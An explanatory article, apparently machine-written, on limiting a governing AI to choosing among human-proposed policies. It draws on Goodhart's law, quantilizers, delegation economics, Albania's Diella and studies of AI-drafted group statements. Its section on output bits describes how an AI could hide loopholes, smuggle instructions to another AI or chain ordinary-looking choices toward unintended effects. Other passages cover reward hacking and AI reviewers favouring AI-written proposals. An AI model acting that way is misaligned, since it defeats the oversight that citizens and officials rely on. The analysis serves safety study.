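# Restricting a Governing AI to Choosing Among Human-Proposed Policies

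## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A governing AI is an artificial intelligence system with the authority to decide which public policies a government adopts. One way to limit the damage it could do is to let it choose only from a menu, the set of policies that people have proposed on one occasion. These could be bills from a legislature, party programmes, plans by experts or recommendations from a citizens' assembly. If the AI chooses none of them, the policy already in force (the fallback) stays. The hope is that a small error in the AI's values then does little harm, because the menu contains nothing stranger than what people already suggest.

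Few authors discuss exactly this arrangement. The ideas behind it come mostly from research on AI systems that pursue a flawed objective very effectively. That research studies game-playing programs, language models and abstract decision-makers, but rarely governments, and much of the dispute is about whether its results apply to them.

### Goodhart's law

The basic worry is older than modern AI. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, quotes this line. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the catchier version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came from Keith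 Hoskin and was popularized by Marilyn Strathern. AI researchers have many small examples. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) recalls a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It steered in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which a measure and a goal can diverge. The measure may be noisy, so that someone who picks basketball players by height alone gets a worse team than the heights would suggest. It may correlate with the goal without causing it (carrying an umbrella does not bring rain). Other agents may manipulate it. Or the link may hold only over the ordinary range of cases, and a strong enough search ends up outside that range. They call this last kind "extremal" Goodhart and find it especially frightening, because the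 problem may not appear under weak optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in current systems, where hard optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in its evaluator's training data, and the evaluator's ratings of those outputs become unreliable.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, where more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every uncounted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the AI can trade away whatever remains of it for more of a counted one. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.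 If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started.

An objective can also go wrong without leaving out a whole attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an AI that controls two railway switches. The humans give 0.9 to the outcome in which both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to the outcomes in which one train makes a needless turn, and 0 to the outcome in which both turn and crash. The AI's values are the same except that it gives the crash 1.0, so it picks the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people have some preferences but regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value can lead the AI to choose the worst outcome. They note that this proves only that such errors exist, and they do not estimate how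 often training would produce one.

Many errors are harmless. In the simplest case, which Wahi (2026) gives in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a score that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks the options correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a "benign" form of Goodhart's law, in which the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Pushing the measure up then still raises the goal, even though the correlation between them fades. In their "strong" form, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal's value is low, so pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum. The average size of the error therefore matters less than whether the options with the best scores are the ones that the score gets wrong.

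### Maximizers and quantilizers

An option's score is the AI's own estimate of how good that option is. A hidden cost is harm that an option would cause but its score doesn't include. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest score, which is why the railway AI causes the crash.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the quantilizer. It also needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before the AI ranks anything. The quantilizer sorts the options by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to some fraction q. It then draws one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, says Taylor suggested using a base of actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them". With q at 1, the quantilizer imitates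 the base. Carey notes that as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over whatever options the base includes.

The random draw is meant to make bizarre options unlikely even when they score well. In MIRI's example, an AI tasked with curing cancer might find that raising the death rate from some other illness lowers cancer rates. If hardly any human would do that, the base gives it almost no weight, and a quantilizer rarely picks it. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% causes, on average, at most ten times the hidden harm of drawing directly from the base. Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably fine, but searching hard for the "best" apple by a faulty standard might turn up only bad ones. *Quantilization*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more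 a theoretical tool than a design that engineers could build.

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the base matters. A text generator has three possible answers to a question. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
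| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone who checked it on ordinary output would be satisfied. A maximizer still returns the third answer every time. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) makes the general point that we may have good reason to think a score is about right on average over the base, but the score can wildly overrate an option with very little base probability and hardly change that average. If the base gives an option one chance in a thousand, overrating it by 1,000 units adds only one unit to the average error.

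### From actions to policies

Taylor was writing about AI agents in general. Applying the idea to a governing AI means replacing the actions a human is likely to perform with the policies people actually propose. This fairly natural substitution suggests an answer to a question Demski and Garrabrant leave open, which is where a "trusted" distribution would come from. But it also changes the idea, because people propose many things they would never carry out themselves, and a party may introduce a bill it expects to fail.

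One example illustrates most of the arguments. A city asks for plans to relieve its housing shortage and receives 100 proposals. Its AI scores each on the number of homes, the cost, the rents and the travel times. Ninety-nine have no hidden harm, but one would cause 1,000 units of harm, on whatever scale the city uses for welfare, and the score misses all of it. Suppose this plan builds on a basin that holds floodwater after storms, and the score doesn't include flooding. The land is cheap because nobody has built there, so the location that makes the plan dangerous also makes it look better than its rivals. This is a small example of the trade Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since the plan lowers the cost, which the score counts, by giving up flood safety, which it omits.

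### Three rules for choosing

An AI that may only choose among human-proposed policies still needs a rule for choosing. It could take the proposal with the highest score, draw at random from the top fraction, or approve any proposal that scores above a fixed bar. People easily confuse these rules, partly because they all sound moderate compared with an AI that can do anything it likes, but they give very different results in the housing example. Suppose that the flood-basin plan has the highest score of the 100 proposals, and that each has the same base probability of 1 in 100.

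| Rule | Chance that the city adopts the flawed plan | Average hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw from the whole menu | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Highest score | Certain | 1,000 |
| Random draw from the top tenth | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Approve everything above a bar | Certain, if the bar is below the top score | 1,000 |

If the flawed plan scored somewhere in the middle, neither choosing the highest-scoring plan nor drawing from the top tenth would cause hidden harm. Restricting the AI to a menu does not by itself determine where the flawed plan scores. An AI that picks the best item on a human-written menu still maximizes, but over fewer options.

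The approval rule has two versions. One approves every proposal above the bar, so it adopts the flawed plan along with the rest if the city can afford them all. The other draws one proposal at random from those above the bar. This resembles a quantilizer, but its risk depends on how many proposals pass. With 50 above the bar, the average hidden cost is 20; with two, it is 500. A quantilizer fixes the fraction of proposals in advance, and that fraction determines the bar. Researchers do not always make this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a "quantilising agent" with a threshold that the designer supplies.

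Some institutions already use random choice to make public decisions. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has been testing a lottery for its Small Research Grants, partly to reduce bias in choosing among the very best applications. Fellows of the Academy first check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw then decides among those that pass. In the terms used here, this is a bar followed by a draw. The bar is fairly low, since about 60% of applicants have passed in each round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. A bad grant also does much less harm than a bad housing policy, so the precedent has limited relevance to choosing policies.

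### A list or a set of probabilities

A menu can serve as a list of permitted options or as a probability distribution over them. A list only rules out the plans that aren't on it. If half the council backs one listed plan and a single eccentric resident proposes another, a maximizer ignores that difference in support. The difference matters a great deal if the menu supplies a base distribution, because how often a quantilizer picks each plan depends on the plan's weight.

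The flood-basin plan shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose that only one resident in a million would have thought of it. A base distribution that closely followed Taylor's suggestion would give the plan a probability of about one in a million, and a random draw would carry an average hidden cost of 0.001 units. Once that resident has submitted the plan, however, it is one of 100 items. If the city weights all the items equally, the average hidden cost of a random draw becomes 10 units, 10,000 times as much. A city that wants the protection of a base distribution therefore has to choose the weights, because the submitted proposals don't determine them.

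The length of the menu also matters, at least for a maximizer. Wahi discusses a common technique for language models in which the system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Searching through more answers can turn up rarer scoring errors. The same is true of a menu of policies. If one proposal in 100 has a flaw that puts it at the top of the ranking, and proposals arrive independently, then a menu of ten contains at least one such proposal about 10% of the time, a menu of 100 about 63% of the time, and a menu of 300 about 95% of the time. Letting more people add proposals brings in more good ideas but, if a maximizer makes the choice, also raises the chance of disaster.

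### Who counts as a proposer

A proposer is a person or body entitled to put a policy on the menu, and the choice of proposers affects everything discussed above. Legislatures and parties answer to voters and produce few proposals, which have usually been through some bargaining. Experts can work out details that others miss, but they may share blind spots. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study a question together before recommending anything. A city could also accept submissions from anyone, including companies with money at stake, but the menu would be much longer and the city would know much less about who wrote each proposal. It could combine these sources, but someone would have to decide what share of the base distribution each one gets.

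### The positions and the points in dispute

There are three positions on who should write the policies a governing AI chooses among. The first limits the AI to choosing and leaves the writing to people. The second lets the AI write options itself, because the options people propose may not include the best policy or even a good one. The third is a compromise in which the AI draws options from a model of what people would plausibly propose. This yields more options than people submit while keeping some tie to human judgment.

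They disagree first about whether Taylor's limit on hidden costs still holds when the base is a menu of proposals, and about how well such a menu represents what people would endorse. They also disagree about manipulation, whether by proposers who learn what the AI rewards, by someone who floods the menu with copies, or by an AI that influences what people propose or supplies the text they submit. Another issue is when amending and combining proposals amounts to writing new ones. The last is the harm the restriction itself could do in a fast-moving crisis, when nobody may have proposed the policy a city needs yet.

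## The case for an AI that only chooses

The simplest argument for the restriction is that it stops the AI from adopting a policy nobody has proposed. The railway AI that Cross and colleagues imagine causes a crash because its values are wrong about that one outcome. If the operators had listed the acceptable switch settings beforehand, they would have left out any that led to the crash. The same faulty AI would then have sent both trains straight on, and nobody would have had to find or fix the error.

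This protection covers dangers that no one foresaw. A menu leaves out every policy that nobody thought of, including dangerous ones that no tester would have thought to check. A city that tells an AI to end its housing shortage might forget to forbid it from driving half the residents away, which would also end the shortage. With a menu, the city doesn't need to forbid this, since no party or citizens' assembly is likely to propose it. The remaining dangers are also more familiar, because courts, newspapers and opposition parties have long experience with bad bills written by people and much less with policies that no person would have come up with.

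Familiar policies can still be ruinous, and governments have adopted such policies without AI. A menu of human proposals is therefore only as safe as its worst item. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, shows that if no option can turn out worse than its score by more than a fixed amount, choosing the highest-scoring option guarantees a result no worse than that option's score minus that amount. A city that was sure its proposals hid only small harms could therefore let a maximizer choose, but it would be wrong to be sure if the proposals included one like the flood-basin plan.

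### How little a choice conveys

The restriction also limits how much of its own thinking the AI can put into a policy. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of N options conveys at most log2(N) bits, so picking one of 100 proposals conveys at most about 6.6 bits. An AI that could type any two letters of the alphabet could convey more, up to 9.4 bits, because there are 676 possible pairs. Humans write the full text of the policy, which may be thousands of letters long.

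Limiting an AI to choosing among human proposals makes some kinds of trickery much harder. An AI that writes a housing bill could put a loophole in one clause and hide its purpose in a definition twenty pages later, but one that only chooses can use only a loophole that some proposer has already written. It also can't fit detailed instructions for another AI into a single choice.

One choice a week among 100 proposals adds up to as many as 345 bits a year, enough for an AI to pick a series of policies that each look ordinary but work together in a way no human intended. The limit also holds only if the AI outputs nothing except its choice. If the city asks it to rank all 100 proposals, its answer can convey about 525 bits, because there are 100 factorial possible rankings. A page of written reasons could convey far more, which is a problem because people who lose their homes to a road scheme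 will want reasons.

Nor do bits measure harm. A yes-or-no decision about going to war conveys one bit.

In 2021 the LessWrong user itaibn0 used the same kind of counting to criticize quantilizers. The post, *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, argues that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a maximizer with few bits of output. A maximizer with n bits of output does as well at any goal as a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/2ⁿ of all strategies, give or take a constant number of bits.

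The proof sketch has two halves. First, suppose that the best strategy a maximizer can describe takes n bits, and that random strings of bits count as strategies, with anything after a complete description ignored. About one random string in 2ⁿ then begins with that description, so a quantilizer with a q of roughly 1/2ⁿ will pick that strategy or one equally good. Second, imagine a numbered list of random strategies. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first of these almost certainly appears within some small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Its number takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so a maximizer with that many bits can describe it.

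itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure, since MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was generally not satisfied with that approach.

The equivalence partly supports restricting a governing AI to choosing. A quantilizer is safe only if it draws at random, and outsiders may find that hard to check. A limit on output is easier to enforce, because officials can build a system that accepts only a number from 1 to 100 from the AI.

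How much a few bits can achieve also depends on what they select from. One reply to the post compares two ways of getting a robot to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands leave the robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q, and therefore a great many bits, to do anything useful. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that draws from the top quarter of what they do will beat them with only two bits. A menu of human proposals is more like the joystick, because people have already ruled out most of the useless options, so a few bits from the AI can improve the result.

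The objection does count against the view that a menu makes a maximizer harmless. Drawing at random from the top tenth of the city's 100 housing proposals uses log2(10), or 3.3 bits of selection, and taking the highest-scoring one uses 6.6. When the flood-basin plan has the top score, those extra 3.3 bits raise the average hidden cost from 100 to 1,000. In this example, the city could get the same protection as the random draw without a quantilizer by choosing ten of the proposals by lot and letting a maximizer pick from those. The flood-basin plan would make the short list one time in ten, so the average hidden cost would again be 100.

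### A person who answers for each option

If an AI can only choose among policies that people propose, every policy has an author whom voters, journalists and judges can question. If a city builds houses on a flood basin and they flood, an inquiry can ask the proposer why they picked the site, which surveys they had read and who was paying them. An AI could explain a plan it had written, but it has no seat, licence or savings to lose. The prospect of being questioned should also improve proposals, since a party that will have to defend a plan at the next election has a reason to check the flood maps first.

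However, writing a proposal is only part of the decision, because the AI still chooses which one to adopt. The proposer can fairly say that they offered one idea among 100 and had no power to adopt it. The officials who installed the AI can say that they didn't pick the plan. Both are right, and residents still have nobody to vote out. The argument is therefore strongest when proposers hold public office and have agreed to defend what they submit, and weakest when anyone can send in a rough idea. The city could require an official to approve each choice, but an official who could refuse would share the AI's authority, and one who couldn't would hardly be responsible.

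### The economics of limiting a delegate

Economists have long studied a related problem, in which a principal needs a decision from an agent who knows more but wants something different. A principal who can't pay the agent according to results can still limit what the agent may choose. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) work out the best such limit in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*.

Their interest began with merger law. Suppose a regulator cares about total welfare, meaning the firm's extra profit plus the gain or loss to consumers. One possible merger would add 10 to profit and cost consumers 4, for a total of 6. Another would add 6 to profit and give consumers 3, for a total of 9. A regulator that approves every merger with a positive total would approve either, so the firm proposes the first. If the regulator instead blocks any merger that hurts consumers, the firm has to propose the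 second, and total welfare rises by 9 instead of 6. But when the first merger is the only one possible, the stricter rule makes the regulator block it and give up a gain of 6.

In the general model, each project has two numbers, u and v. The agent gets u from the project and the principal gets v + αu, where v concerns only the principal and α is the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. The agent has a random number of projects and knows what they are. The principal knows only the probabilities, but can check u and v for the project the agent picks. The principal announces in advance which projects it will permit, and the agent takes the permitted one with the highest u.

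For each value of u, the best permitted set contains the projects whose v is at least some minimum r(u). A naive principal would permit every project that benefits it, setting the minimum at −αu. Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should be stricter and forbid some projects that would benefit the principal. It should be stricter about projects from which the agent gains more.

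To see why, suppose the principal starts with the naive rule and raises the minimum very slightly. The newly banned projects were worth almost nothing to the principal, so it loses almost nothing by banning them. But sometimes the agent would have picked one of them and must now take another permitted project, which is on average worth much more to the principal. This gain is larger when the banned project has a high u, because more of the agent's other options have a lower u.

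In one example, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, v is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and α is 0, so the principal cares only about v. The agent's number of projects follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for independent random arrivals) with mean μ. The minimum v is then r(u) = μu / (4 + μu). The table gives some values of this minimum and the share of all projects that the rule permits. The naive rule sets the minimum at 0 and permits half of all projects.

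| Average number of projects | Minimum v when u is 0.5 | Minimum v when u is 1 | Share permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 7% |

An agent with many projects probably has at least one that the principal would love, so the principal loses little by banning nearly everything else. If α is 1 and the agent has four projects on average, the best rule in this example permits exactly the mergers that don't hurt consumers, whatever their profit.

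The permitted set also depends on how far apart the two parties' interests are. Under fairly mild conditions, the share of permitted projects falls as the principal puts less weight on the agent's payoff. In Armstrong and Vickers's numerical examples, it also tends to fall when the projects the agent likes are more often bad for the principal. An older model by Bengt Holmstrom led to the ally principle, that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. But according to Armstrong and Vickers, later work by Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek found that the better-aligned agent may deserve less discretion when the best permitted set has gaps in it.

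None of the work discussed here applies this model to a governing AI, but parts of it carry over well. The city is the principal, the AI is the agent, and the AI's score corresponds to u. The model explains why a limit can help even when it excludes good policies, and why a longer menu calls for a stricter limit. It also suggests that the plans the AI scores highest should face the toughest independent checks, which would have been wise for the flood basin, where cheap land raised the score.

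The model's assumptions about who knows what fit the city less well. Only the agent in the model knows which projects exist, whereas the city's menu is public. Armstrong and Vickers point out that a principal who knew how many projects there were, and could inspect them all for free, would demand to see them and choose for itself. The city can read all 100 plans and still not know which would work, which is why it wants an AI. Holmstrom's model is closer, since every option is available and only the agent observes the state of the world. But it arranges the options along a single line, like tax rates, and housing plans can't be arranged that way.

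A more serious difference is that the principal in the model can see what a chosen project is worth to it. The city can't base a threshold on a plan's hidden costs because it can't see them. *A model of delegated project choice* (Armstrong and Vickers 2009), a later version of the paper, adds the case where the principal can't observe the agent's payoff. That doesn't cover the city's problem, because flood damage falls on the principal.

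Authorship also plays no part in the model, where the principal permits projects according to their worth. A menu of human proposals instead admits plans because humans wrote them, and such plans can be worth a lot or a little. Delegation theory therefore supports limiting a governing AI, but it gives no special reason to limit it to human proposals. It would favour a further step in which a council or court removes proposals from the menu before the AI sees them.

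Any such limit works only if the principal sticks to it. If the agent reports that it has no permitted project, the principal will be tempted to allow one it had banned. A city would feel the same pressure whenever the AI rejected the whole menu and left an unpopular fallback policy in place. Armstrong and Vickers set aside rules that approve projects with some probability, partly because they find it hard to imagine anyone committing to such a rule in practice. The British Academy's grant lottery is a small counterexample. A quantilizer would need a similar commitment because it too chooses at random.

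In the second half of the paper, the agent has to work to find projects. The principal may then permit some projects that harm the principal, to keep the agent looking. With an AI that only chooses, the people who write proposals do the searching instead, and they may learn what the AI rewards.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In a public tender, companies submit bids and officials choose one. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said an AI called Diella would oversee all the country's public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella is the nearest real case to a governing AI that chooses among human proposals, although it deals with contracts rather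 than policies.

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, and its work changed little for a long time after it was named a minister. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting, says it helped citizens apply for government services and would "soon" summarize bids to assess which company was best qualified. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW, the German broadcaster, that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Its legal position was also doubtful, which makes it a poor candidate to answer for a bad contract. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* treats the appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18.

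Prosecutors meanwhile began investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by a network of investigative journalists, reported that prosecutors accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted no one by August 2026. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

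Prosecutors said that the suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, and accused three businessmen of helping through false invoices and sham participation in tenders, Tirana Times reported. An AI that no one could bribe would not have stopped the alleged scheme. It would have compared the bids it received, including the fake ones, and companies with grounds to challenge the result would have been too frightened to do so.

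By late 2026 the government's promise had changed. On 11 November, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*, the prime minister said he was aiming for a procurement process run entirely through AI. Six days later Rama presented a new model of centralized procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's summary of the model, says that technology will support every step but humans will still make the decisions. Rama said in the same speech that the country was ready to start building the new electronic system, so the system did not yet exist more than a year after the announcement. Albania therefore offers no evidence about whether an AI would choose well among bids.

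The November plan also nearly reverses the arrangement that this argument supports. Officials would make the decisions, while AI would analyse risks and help draft the tender documents. Rama expected Diella to supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Whoever writes a tender's specifications can strongly influence which companies are able to win it, and an AI that only picked from finished bids would not have that power.

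## The case for an AI that writes the options itself

An AI that is only allowed to choose can do no better than the best option it is given. If all 100 of the city's housing plans are mediocre, it will pick a mediocre plan, however well it understands housing. An AI that writes options could also repair a plan. If it noticed that the cheapest site is a flood basin, it could keep the plan's financing and move the homes uphill. An AI that can only choose would have to accept the plan with its flaw or reject it.

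Human authorship is also weak evidence of safety, since a person wrote the flood-basin plan. If the city is worried about harm, it could check each policy for it, regardless of who wrote the policy. If the AI added its own plans to the human ones, the city would keep every option it had before, so the result would be at least as good as long as the AI scored plans correctly.

Letting the AI write its own plans could be worthwhile even though the score may be wrong. Suppose it could write a plan worth 50 units more than the best human plan, on the scale where the flood is a loss of 1,000. Letting it write would be better on average as long as this raised the chance of a disaster as bad as the flood by less than 5 percentage points. Much of the dispute is about how large that increase is, and how much worse than the flood the disaster could be.

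### A formal model of an AI government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists at ETH Zürich, state this position mathematically in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024). They imagine an AI that makes decisions such as setting tax rates and public spending, which they think involve too much data and too many pleas for parliaments to consider. They want proof that the AI is aligned before it takes office, because a single bad decision could outweigh all the benefits.

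In their model, each person has a utility u for every possible state of society, and a welfare function W = (average of uᵐ)^(1/m) combines these utilities into one number. When m is 1, W is the ordinary average. As m falls, people who are badly off count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. An AI is aligned if and only if it always acts to maximize the expected value of W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow its action and γ, a number below 1, makes later welfare count for less.

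The AI can't observe the future, so it needs a world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The AI uses this model to simulate possible futures, asks a sample of residents how satisfied they would be in each, and takes the action with the highest estimated total satisfaction.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that if the world model is accurate enough, there is a policy within ε of the best possible total. The model is accurate enough if, for every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted outcomes is below ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / 8R². This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and R is the gap between the best and worst possible totals.

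This condition is demanding. If γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of R, the divergence must be below 0.000000125. By a standard inequality, the model's probability for any event one step ahead could then be wrong by at most 0.025 percentage points. If it put the chance of a recession next year at 20%, the true chance would have to lie between 19.975% and 20.025%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cruder model might also work, though the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that governments could use such policies as a primary tool, because the policies would maximize "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

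The sample of residents can also miss harm. If W counts only the worst-off person and the AI asks 1,000 residents out of 100,000, it has a 99% chance of not asking that person.

### Filtering by consequences

Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore also define a weaker goal. They call a policy "safe" if, with high probability, each action it might take leaves society in a state where the best later decisions could still achieve a minimum expected welfare, ω. Blocking the actions that fail a test can make any AI safe in this sense, even one whose workings nobody understands.

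The test uses the world model to estimate each action's total value, and an action passes if the estimate is at least γω + U + α. U is the highest immediate satisfaction any state could give. Including it prevents an action from passing merely because people would enjoy its first effects. The margin for error is α. If no action passes, the AI stops acting, which in the city's case would leave the fallback in force.

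This filter doesn't depend on who wrote an action, so it rejects a human bill that would ruin the city and can pass an AI-written bill that wouldn't. Adding options also widens the part of α that covers sampling error only slowly, because that part depends on the number of actions through the square root of a logarithm. Going from 100 possible actions to a million would widen it by less than three quarters.

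Another part of α covers the world model's worst error over all the available actions, which is a difficulty for an AI that writes its own policies. A model built from the record of past policies will probably make its worst errors about policies unlike any in the record. Adding one such policy would raise the margin for every action, so fewer familiar policies would pass too. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that the filter would block everything if the model were poor enough. A list of human proposals could help by limiting the AI to actions whose effects the model can predict.

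Nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without knowing how society works, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate. If that estimate is still too high, the flood-basin plan could pass whether a person or an AI wrote it. It might pass even with a perfect model, because "safe" rules out only damage that later decisions couldn't repair, and a city can recover from a flood. The proofs also assume that people's preferences never change and that people can judge a whole state of society when asked.

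### Group statements

Experiments on whether people prefer what AI writes have mostly used short texts. The best known involved the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of British residents questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion. One language model then drafted many group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winners. The members criticized the statement they liked best, and the system wrote revised versions.

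To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, after being trained and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

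In other groups, deliberation with the machine also brought people's views closer together. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

However, the mediators were not professionals, and each submitted a single statement, whereas the machine submitted the winner of a simulated election among many drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, says that this election contributed most to the high endorsement. The machine's advantage may therefore come more from choosing well than from writing well. The experiment doesn't show that the machine would have beaten the winner of the same kind of election among a dozen human statements, which is the comparison that matters for a menu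 of human proposals.

The follow-up also warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could lead to short, bland statements, and notes that the original system had no special mechanism for making its drafts represent the group's range of views. Even in a fair vote, people may find that none of the statements expresses what they think.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) compared writing with choosing more directly, though with simulated voters. It used a standard that protects minorities. Roughly, 30% of voters can block a statement if more than 70% of the possible statements are ones they all like better. A language model's statements usually did well by this standard. But when the model was not properly tuned to the population, its statements did significantly worse than those from an algorithm that only picked from a sample of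 existing ones.

### Statements that nobody submitted

A menu of human proposals can leave out a position that many people share because none of them wrote it down. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) addresses this problem for public consultations. Earlier systems chose a representative set from the statements users had submitted. The new method uses a language model to predict how much each participant would like any statement, including one nobody has written yet, and to write the statement that a group of participants would like most.

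The aim is a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Justified representation is one condition for this. For 100 participants and a list of five statements, it requires that if any 20 participants would all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the list. A list drawn from submitted statements can meet this condition for those statements and still fail a group whose shared view nobody wrote down.

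The proof of this guarantee assumes that the model answers its questions perfectly, as the sequel *Generative Social Choice* (2025) explains. With real models, the guarantee depends on how well they predict opinions about new statements. It also covers only how well the list represents people's views, so a perfectly representative list could consist entirely of policies that would fail.

### Rules for sharing money

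An AI can also design rules and let people experience the results. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), people played an online game for real money. Each player could keep a sum or invest it for the group's benefit. The researchers trained an AI to win players' votes by designing a rule for sharing out the proceeds. Players tried its rule and a rival one, then voted between them. The AI's rule partly made up for differences in starting wealth and gave less to players who contributed little. It was more popular than several standard rules and the rules that human players designed.

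This is a fairly direct comparison with a menu of human proposals, and the voters had seen how each rule affected their earnings. But the AI had been trained to win votes, so its success is little evidence about effects that voters would miss.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) went further by measuring results as well as popularity. Players shared a resource that could run out, and an AI decided how much of it each player received. The AI, which was trained on simulated players that imitated real ones, became more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily cut the share of anyone who failed to give back. Human players ended up with a larger surplus than under the baseline rules. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote an explainable version, which performed about as well and was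 more popular.

People could take a policy idea from an AI, check it, and submit it under their own names, disclosing its source. A city that limits its governing AI to choosing among human-proposed policies could then benefit from AI-written policies without giving its AI the right to add them.

### Full policy proposals

There is less evidence on complete policies. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), experts ranked recommendations on Chinese social security written by human researchers and two language models. The recommendations shared a common format meant to hide who wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 ranked above the researchers, but GPT-4o ranked last on nine of the ten recommendations. The AI proposals tended to include specific figures and international comparisons, while the human ones stayed closer to general frameworks. Both models are now old, so the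 result probably understates what current AI can write. However, the experts judged only the text, and specific figures can make a plan look better than it is.

A governing AI that writes would also have to judge its own work against other people's. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) tested something similar with research proposals. Human reviewers scored human and AI authors about equally, at around 3.5. The AI reviewers did not:

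| Reviewer | AI-written proposals | Human-written proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

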